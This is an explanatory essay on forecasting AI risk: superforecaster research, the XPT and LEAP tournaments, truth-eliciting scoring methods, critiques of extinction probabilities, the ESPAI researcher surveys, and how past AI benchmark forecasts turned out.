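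Tetlock found that experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they knew. Those who explained everything with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, were less accurate than the foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own speciality.

Tetlock and Mellers then looked for better forecasters. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. The questions included Spanish bond yields during the Greek debt crisis and deaths in naval clashes in the South China Sea, and most closed between a month and a year after they opened.

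The project assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. After each year, the organisers named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together. In the first year this group had a Brier score of 0.25, against 0.37 for everyone else. The version of the score used here runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

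Part of that gap was luck, since the organisers chose the winners after seeing the scores. Luck alone would have returned the winners to the average the following year, but about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, and the correlation between people's results in successive years was about 0.65. Working with other strong forecasters may explain some of their later success. The project's combined forecasts beat those of IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

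This is strong evidence that forecasting skill exists and that organisers can measure it on questions that close within a year. It is weaker evidence about how forecasters compare with specialists, because the control group was a separate crowd of ordinary forecasters, not a panel of experts.

There is also some evidence that the skill carries over to new subjects. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 17 superforecasters and 1,284 members of the public ten questions about COVID-19, the weather, share prices and oil prices, all concerning outcomes less than four weeks ahead. The typical superforecaster's error was about a third of a standard deviation lower than that of a typical member of the public offered a similar prize. But the median superforecaster spent 135 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 minutes for the median member of that comparison group.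 Some of the skill may be a willingness to work at the question, which is just as useful to a client but would be easier to find in other people.

Direct comparisons with specialists have given mixed results. Karger and colleagues cite results from the forecasting website Metaculus in which keen amateurs beat public health professionals on short-range questions about the pandemic. In the XPT, however, forecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

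The case is weakest for long-range forecasts. The Good Judgment Project did not test forecasts for 2050 or 2100, and the experts Tetlock studied were barely better than chance at five years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that better forecasting may bring only modest gains, and only for forecasts one to five years ahead, though they think even that could save a great many lives.

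### How the institute built the XPT and LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the XPT to combine specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the two groups to talk to each other, compete in teams for money and converge on good predictions.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, as does Hadshar. Other accounts report 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The groups were nearly equal in size either way, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the results.

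The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up entirely of specialists or entirely of superforecasters and discussed their forecasts on message boards. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each contained both groups. Finally, each team read a summary of another team's reasoning before its members made their final forecasts. The institute rewarded accuracy, including accuracy in predicting other participants' answers. It also paid for written reasons that helped others forecast better, to discourage participants from keeping good arguments to themselves, as they might in an ordinary contest.

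Several participants described the experience in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted live calls instead of comment threads. A third commenter gave the drop-out rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the specialists who finished were unusually patient with this kind of work.

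LEAP takes much less of participants' time at once but runs for much longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of five or six questions each, which began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. From the second year, the organisers will repeat some questions to see how each person's views have changed. At launch the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. There were also 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had put real effort into the institute's earlier studies.

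Experts earn $2,000 a year for completing every survey, and superforecasters earn $1,000. Superforecasters still spent longer on each survey, a median of 90 minutes compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public. Everyone explains their forecasts in writing, and the institute gives prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations.

Many LEAP questions ask for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a quantity, so the organisers need a proper scoring rule for percentiles. If *x* is the forecast for percentile *q* and *y* is the true value, the penalty is

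S = *q*(*y* − *x*) if *y* ≥ *x*, and (1 − *q*)(*x* − *y*) if *y* < *x*

For the 25th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each unit by which a forecast is too high and 0.25 for each unit by which it is too low. If a forecaster raises her answer slightly, her expected penalty per unit rises by 0.75 times the probability that the truth lies below her answer and falls by 0.25 times the probability that it lies above. These effects balance when she thinks there is a 25% chance that the truth lies below her answer, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting her actual 25th percentile. Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top few forecasters can undo this incentive by tempting people to gamble on extreme answers.

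### Rewarding honesty about the distant future

A prize for being right about 2100 will not motivate many people in 2026. Economists and psychologists have developed several ways to pay for honest answers sooner, all of which use other people's judgments in place of the outcome that isn't yet known.

Under reciprocal scoring, the organisers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and aim for the truth, her best way to match them is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

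Karger and colleagues set this out in a model. Let θ be the unknown truth, *f* a forecaster's answer and *f̄* the average answer of the others. Her satisfaction is

U = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − C(*e*)

where α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and C(*e*) is the cost of her effort. The answer that maximises U, given what she has learned, is

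*f* = [α E(θ) + π E(*f̄*)] / (α + π)

where E stands for her expectation. If everyone's information is noisy but right on average, she expects the others to land where she does. Both terms then equal her own best estimate, so she reports it. A larger prize also makes more research worthwhile.

The same formula applies when the others share an error. Suppose she believes an AI milestone will arrive in 2040 but expects the other group to say 2060, and the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth. Her best answer is then (2040 + 3 × 2060)/4, or 2055. If she also believes 2060, she reports 2060, matches the others and collects her prize. The payments don't reveal the error in either case.

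Another danger is that forecasters will be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who are asked how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if all three know that at least one of them always does the serious work, and expect serious work to lead to the same answer, the other two have to do it as well. The method therefore depends on forecasters with strong reputations.

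Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 with their ten short-range questions. They randomly assigned the 1,284 members of the public to three groups. The first could win prizes for accuracy under ordinary scoring, the second for coming close to the superforecasters' answers, and the third only by lottery. On best guesses, the first two groups had nearly identical median errors, −0.53 and −0.52 on a standardised scale where lower is better, against −0.34 for the lottery group. On full ranges, the first group did slightly better than the second, −0.61 against −0.51. People therefore seem to try about as hard to predict good forecasters' answers as to predict the outcomes, at least over four weeks. The experiment couldn't test what happens when the good forecasters are all wrong.

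A second study came closer to that. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues gave two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters two weeks to estimate American deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The forecasters had to imagine that the government imposed each policy immediately. Otherwise, a forecaster asked how many people would die if a mask mandate passed might give a high number, because mandates are more likely to pass when the epidemic is bad.

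The two teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. Karger and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the forecasts are stable. But the pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual count was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Both teams drew on published models and news reports, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. In a later survey, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, though the average difference was only 15%.

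In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. People are rewarded for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If *x̄*ₖ is the share of people who gave answer *k* and *ȳ*ₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, each person who gave that answer receives ln(*x̄*ₖ/*ȳ*ₖ), plus a separate reward for predicting the shares well.

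Suppose 30% of a panel answer yes to a question about a future AI disaster, but the panel typically predicted that 20% would. Those who said yes score ln(0.30/0.20), about 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.80), about −0.13. This favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as a hint about what others think. Someone who believes in the disaster will usually expect more believers than a sceptic would, so she will expect her real answer to be more common than the panel predicted. The proof assumes a large panel whose members started from the same background beliefs, which is doubtful for AI.

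Karger and colleagues cite an experiment by Frank and others in which the method made people more honest in online surveys, but honest people can still be wrong. If everyone on the panel says no and predicts that everyone else will, the logarithm is zero and they all get the same payment, whether or not the disaster is coming. Choice matching, a related method that LEAP's organisers are considering along with reciprocal scoring, can also reward a panel whose members all make the same mistake, because it pays people partly for how well those who gave the same answer predicted the whole group's answers.

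LEAP also asks its panel to predict a later vote. The question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asks what percentage of the panel will choose each as the best description at the end of 2030. The results caused some confusion when they came out, because a predicted share of votes is not a probability. In December 2030 the institute will put the question to the panel, or to a new panel with a similar mix of experts if the original is no longer available.

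Unlike the other two methods, a vote tests forecasts against later events, since the voters will have seen five more years of AI. It suits questions that are too vague for a statistic but that people can judge in hindsight. Nobody knows yet how well it works, because the vote is four years away. Panellists who forecast slow progress in 2025 may tend to see slow progress in 2030, and if most of them misread the evidence in the same direction, the forecasters who predicted the misreading will win. A vote also cannot settle forecasts of human extinction.

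### The specialists' reply

Good forecasters usually begin with the base rate for similar events and then adjust it for the details of the case. Psychologists call this the outside view, and they call reasoning from the details themselves the inside view. According to one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the argument over AI in the XPT was more about which of these views to take than about when powerful systems would arrive.

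Specialists reply that base rates are useful only while the future resembles the past. No technology has yet killed everyone, so a forecaster who starts from the history of technology will give a low probability of extinction from AI. She would start from the same low figure for any invention, including one that would in fact kill everyone. Someone who understands how AI systems work may see a reason why this case is different. The estimate also depends on whether AI is compared to earlier machines, whose record is reassuring, or to the arrival of a more capable species, which has gone much worse for the species already there. Specialists argue that success in forecasting tournaments, on questions such as bond yields, doesn't qualify anyone to choose between those comparisons.

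This is a serious objection to relying on superforecasters for distant risks, but it doesn't show that specialists can tell when a trend will break. Ernest Rutherford, who knew more about the atomic nucleus than almost anyone, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the first reactor ran. Tetlock's hedgehogs also had detailed reasons for thinking their case was special, and those reasons made their forecasts worse.

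Superforecasters don't always expect less change than experts do. In LEAP's first three surveys they mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed they tended to expect somewhat slower progress. But in February 2026, respondents to the fifth survey predicted when an AI system would beat a superforecaster score from 2024 on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

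Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many of those superforecasters expected the test to be easy to beat for reasons that had little to do with judgment, such as its many questions on weather, sport and finance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the matter. Its Warren Hatch says that people will keep an advantage over machines when data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines then rely too heavily on the past. AI specialists similarly complain that superforecasters rely too heavily on the past.

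## The case that researchers' numbers are opinions, not forecasts

Specialists and superforecasters accuse each other of reasoning badly about AI risk, but both assume they have some basis for their estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that they do. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that published probabilities of human extinction from AI are guesses and that governments should not act on them. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts and runs ESPAI, also calls her survey's figures rough. She collects them anyway because governments will act on somebody's guesses and she wants them to know what AI researchers guess.

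The dispute reached the newspapers in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND, who calls such figures "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says the predictions vary so much "because we are clueless". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that 10% is not an unreasonable estimate.

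### Whether the numbers have any basis

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability has no authority by itself. They point out that if someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone sensible would ask for evidence. They think good reasons matter even more when a government wants to use the number to limit people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download. A forecaster might justify her number by how often similar things have happened, by a theory, or by her own record of accuracy, but they argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

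Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group called a reference class. They can choose the class in several ways, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. The choice is harder in politics. Tetlock has suggested that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is evidence about whether somebody will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, counting the deaths AI has already caused would probably give a tiny estimate, but it would be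 for today's systems and not the ones people are worried about.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that no past frequency settles how likely AI is to cause extinction. But this counts against low estimates as much as high ones, and they don't treat the two alike. They say that if they had to trust anyone's figures, they would trust the superforecasters' (0.38%) over the AI experts' (3%), because trained forecasters have done better than domain experts in the past. Those results came largely from subjects such as geopolitics, which they consider too different from AI extinction for a good record to carry over. If the record doesn't carry over, it gives them no reason to prefer the lower figure.

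A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should happen from the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers assume that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain, then estimate how much a brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor say these assumptions are far weaker than the ones about asteroids and don't address loss of control at all.

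Some people have built models of the whole risk. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive and uses them to roughly estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, combines a series of conditional probabilities and estimates a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI. These models help people find the step they disagree about. But the probabilities that go into them are themselves judgments, so the models don't base AI risk estimates on past events, as impact records do for asteroids.

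Bates also warns that the average from such a model is misleading. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and a modeller can't tell whether each has a 1% chance or a 50% chance. The average for each step is 25.5%, and multiplying the three averages gives a risk of about 1.7%. But the steps can combine in eight equally likely ways, and in seven of them the risk is 0.25% or less. Nearly all of the average comes from the eighth, in which every step has a 50% chance and the risk is 12.5%. The modeller could honestly report that the risk is 1.7% or that it is probably below 0.3%.

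Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar problem with scoring rules. A forecaster who is unsure of the probability gets the best expected score by reporting the average of her range, but many people would take the middle of the range to be her real belief. They give this as one reason published estimates may be too high. But the average is the right number for a decision, because it is the chance at which she should be willing to bet. The problem is therefore mostly one of explaining what the number means.

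### Whether anyone could detect exaggeration

A forecaster's record may also fail to show whether she exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always states it. G does too, except that she states 1% when the true probability is lower. They forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, or about a trillion for the better Brier score.

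The reason is that F and G differ only on events whose true probability *p* is below G's floor, ε = 0.01. On each of these, G's expected Brier penalty is higher than F's by (ε − *p*)². Averaged over all the events, the difference is

∫₀^ε (ε − *p*)² d*p* = ε³/3

or about 0.0000003. A score on a single event varies far more than that by luck. The effect of luck on an average of *N* scores shrinks only with the square root of *N*, so *N* has to be of the order of 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion.

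Much of this figure comes from letting F and G answer different questions. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out when the organisers compare two people, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Organisers who asked only about rare events would need far fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. She expects about three to happen, but almost certainly none will. If her probabilities were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

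Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the exaggeration of rare dangers "empirically undetectable", because the organisers of an elicitation could test for it by asking forecasters about dam failures or large earthquakes. The test would show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers in general, but she might still be wrong about AI.

### From an unreliable number to a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons to expect exaggerated estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in the AI safety community a high estimate can show commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low. They think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify the numbers they rely on, and that people who oppose restrictions don't carry the same burden. This is a view about political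 legitimacy, and a reader could reject it while accepting everything they say about forecasting. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering the public without its consent would put the burden of proof on the companies.

One commenter on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. Another asked what the probability is supposed to assume about safety work. Analysts can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, and they can compare climate policies with a world in which nobody cuts emissions. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so it's hard to say what "no safety work" would mean. Two researchers who both answer 5% may therefore be imagining quite different futures.

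How much accuracy a government needs depends on the decision. A risk modeller commenting on AI critic Gary Marcus's blog recommends first working out how high the risk would have to be to change the decision. If a government would fund more safety research at any extinction risk above 0.1%, it can do so whether it believes the XPT's specialists (3%) or its superforecasters (0.38%). If it would halt AI development only at a risk above 1%, it has to decide which group to believe.

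Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about drastic measures of this sort, because even small probabilities can justify them in a cost-benefit calculation. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, a 1% risk of extinction corresponds to 83 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk to 830,000. A government that multiplies deaths by probabilities could reach very different conclusions depending on which guess it starts from. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check, and they praise the XPT for publishing its participants' reasoning. They are much harsher about large surveys of researchers. They call the combined numbers from these surveys "misinformative" and want policymakers to ignore them.

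### How ESPAI asks about extinction

ESPAI is the best-known survey of this kind. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had published at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Earlier rounds covered only two of the conferences. AI Impacts offered most respondents $50, and the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". According to Grace's *FAQ* for AI Impacts, 2,778 people replied.

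The questionnaire has more questions than respondents would want to answer, so AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of them. Because the selection is random, each smaller group should resemble the whole sample. This also lets the organisers word the same question differently for different groups and compare the answers. Only about a quarter of respondents answered a particular question about extinction because the others had received a different version, but some critics concluded that the others had skipped it.

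In all three versions, respondents estimate the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. One version is about future AI advances in general, another is about people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third is about AI advances within the next 100 years. In a separate question, respondents divide 100% among possible long-run effects of advanced AI, one of which is an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In 2023 the median was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other.

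Researchers disagree widely, which the medians don't show. On the general version of the question, 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The middle 90% of language models' answers to the same question ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' closer agreement is not a reason to trust them more, since they learned from much of the same text. But the researchers' answers are so far apart that many of them must be badly wrong, whatever the true risk is.

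AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports that the median on the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median answer rose from 5% to 10% in a year, but that does not mean researchers' fear of AI doubled. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, and because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small change of opinion can move the median that far. In the pooled data, 51% of answers were 10% or above, so the pooled median would have been below 10% if one or two respondents in a hundred had given lower answers.

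The question also covers more than extinction. Grace concedes that it's unclear how much of the probability refers to everyone dying, and some respondents' written comments suggest that it may be a small part. A researcher who expects AI systems to take permanent control while people go on living would include that outcome in her answer. This makes the survey's figure hard to compare with the 3% from the XPT's specialists, which covers only extinction.

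### Grace's case for asking anyway

One of Grace's two reasons for collecting these guesses is to test the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity. If true, that would be a good reason for the public to relax, but the survey shows it is false. This argument only requires ESPAI to work as an opinion poll, though that is harder with a low response rate, and only 15% of those invited took part in 2023.

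Grace's other reason is that policy already depends on guesses. A government that speeds up or regulates a technology is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if nobody writes the guess down. She prefers a good model where one exists. Without one, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of the official who has to decide.

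This argument is less secure than her first, because it assumes that researchers know something relevant that officials don't. One of Grace's own results casts some doubt on that. The median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace fairly uses this to show that people with a special interest in AI risk aren't driving the result. But if people who have barely considered the subject give the same median as the whole sample, the number may not reflect much expertise. Grace also says that those who have thought about it a lot give similar or somewhat higher answers, so more thought doesn't seem to make the worry go away.

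Stating a guess also lets other people argue with it. If an official privately assumes that the risk is zero, nobody can ask her why. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still prefer words to numbers. They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but they praise it for being blunt and leaving out probabilities. They also doubt that numbers clearly convey how worried someone is. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, but Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower.

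Grace advises readers to treat the survey's numbers as a reason for more careful analysis and not to act on the exact figures. The survey's authors similarly warned about the 2023 results that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". Gizmodo quoted the warning in an article headlined *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. The headline presented the median of widely scattered guesses as a finding and left out disempowerment, which the estimate also covered. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to worry about how such numbers are used outside the survey report.

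It is safer to read the survey as a record of opinion, and its other questions support that reading. According to Portfolio, when researchers were asked in the 2024 round which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose slower progress, 34% chose faster progress, and 29% chose the current pace. Researchers therefore don't all treat a 10% risk as a reason to slow down. However, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, which a government could support without deciding whose probability is right.

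The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University a version of ESPAI's general question, and their median answer before the event was about 50%. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and more than two years had passed since the 2023 survey, which may partly explain the high figure, but people who go to an event about AI risk are also likely to be unusually worried about it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description of such figures as a measure of how much different groups fret about AI.

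### Experts who won't give a number

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the risk that, before 2050, advanced AI would cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some said too little is known to make any estimate. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, while other respondents thought it was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak.

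Researchers have a professional reason for this caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) notes that AI researchers gained a bad reputation by promising too much, which contributed to the "AI winters", periods when the field fell out of favour. Academics became wary of predictions and concentrated on results they could demonstrate. A researcher may therefore refuse to give a number even if she is quite worried about AI, because she thinks the question can't be answered or because her training has taught her not to speculate in public.

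Leaving these people out can change the median a lot. Imagine a panel of 50 in which ten refuse. Of the 40 who answer, 16 say 1%, eight say 5% and 16 say 20%, so the published median is 5%. If all ten refusers privately thought the risk was below 1%, the median for the whole panel would be 1%. If they all thought it was above 20%, the median would be 20%. More generally, if a share *r* of a panel refuses, the full median could lie anywhere between these two points in the ranking of the stated answers:

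(0.5 − *r*)/(1 − *r*) and 0.5/(1 − *r*)

If a fifth of the panel refuses to answer, the median for the full panel, had everyone answered, would lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the stated answers. If half the panel refuses, the stated answers put no limit on that median.

Even this calculation assumes that everyone who refuses to answer has a number in mind. Someone who says that nobody can know the risk may have no number, and then the panel as a whole has no median. The published figure describes only the people who were willing to guess. If confident researchers are more willing to guess than doubtful ones, the figure will also overstate the field's confidence.

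Refusal is hard to detect in ESPAI. On average, 96% of the people who saw one of its ordinary questions answered it, and Grace takes this as good evidence that people who think the risk is implausible weren't dropping out. It doesn't show that they all thought the question was answerable. A sceptic can ignore the invitation, close the questionnaire early, or type a number she doesn't believe. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. If a sceptic types 50% because she has no idea, she raises the mean as much as someone who believes the chance of disaster is 50%. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link to explain why. Only 12 people used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, like support for slowing AI down.

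Organisers could offer "nobody can estimate this" as an answer and publish, alongside the median, the share of people who choose it. They could also accept answers that aren't single probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but argues that analysts have other ways to express uncertainty and needn't always ask for a probability. An expert who believes only that the risk is between 0.1% and 20% could then give that range. An official would find such an answer harder to use, particularly if a decision depended on whether the risk was above 1%.

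## How forecasts about AI have fared once the answers were known

Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of extinction from AI, but they accept forecasts that can be checked within a few years. People have made such forecasts about AI since at least 2018, mostly of test scores and sometimes of revenue, risks or working time. Enough outcomes are now known to see whether the forecasters tend to err in one direction.

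### The first answers from the XPT

The XPT's participants made their forecasts just before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute describes four of the AI results. Three are scores that language models reached on benchmarks: MATH, a set of school competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The two groups had given these outcomes the following probabilities:

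| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further out on all four.

The event in the olympiad question happened, so a forecast with probability *f* receives a Brier penalty of (*f* − 1)² and a logarithmic penalty of −ln *f*. For the superforecasters, these are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and −ln 0.023 = 3.77. For the experts, they are (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 and −ln 0.086 = 2.45. The superforecasters' penalty is 14% higher than the experts' under the Brier rule and 54% higher under the logarithmic rule. A forecast of 50% would have received penalties of 0.25 and 0.69.

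If no AI system had won gold, the superforecasters would have scored better, with a Brier penalty of 0.0005 against the experts' 0.007. The gold medal is only one outcome, so it is fair but far from conclusive evidence that the experts' figure was more sensible in 2022. It was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' figure as on the superforecasters', so a reader who beforehand thought the two figures equally likely to be right should now give the experts' figure a 79% chance.

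The four questions are closely linked, because progress in language models raises many scores at once. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results would multiply to about one in 32,000 and the experts' to about one in 500, which would make the forecasters look much worse than the results do separately.

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thinks there is a 10% chance that language models will improve very fast over the next three years. If they do, she gives each of the four outcomes an 80% chance, and if they don't, she gives each 2%. Her probability for any one outcome is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8%, almost exactly the superforecasters' average. Her probability for all four together is about 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or 4%. If the outcomes were independent, that probability would be only about 1 in 11,000.

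This forecaster could be perfectly calibrated and still miss all four questions, because she was surprised only once, by how fast language models improved. Testing her calibration would require seeing how often such surprises happen to her over many separate periods or subjects. But the links between the questions don't fully excuse the superforecasters. All four outcomes together can't be more likely than the least likely of them, so even if the questions were as closely linked as possible, the superforecasters gave what happened at most a 2.3% chance.

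Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The institute also surveyed educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to ranking roughly third from the bottom in a group of a hundred.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the average participant by about one standard deviation, which would place it in the top sixth of participants. Taking the median helps because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out, but it can't remove a mistake that most people share, such as expecting language models to improve slowly.

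Individual participants were still less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. Weak evidence suggests that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. The rules benefited from the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, predicting no change would have been even less accurate than the superforecasters' forecasts. The rules' success is therefore a reason not to expect too much from forecasters in general, but it is a poor guide to forecasting AI.

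Participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Facilities that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, and they were closer on AI but further off on climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or specialists may generally expect fast progress in the technology they work on, and AI happened to progress quickly. Four linked questions about AI and a few about climate aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

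### Earlier and later benchmark forecasts

*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a talk by Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus about a tournament that ran from December 2018 to December 2019. The organisers interviewed people to find 100 questions about AI that policymakers would care about, and collected 2,700 predictions. The average Brier score on the questions resolved by then was 0.146. This is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but may not be better than forecasting the base rate every time. If only 18% of the events happened, forecasting 18% for each would have scored about 0.148.

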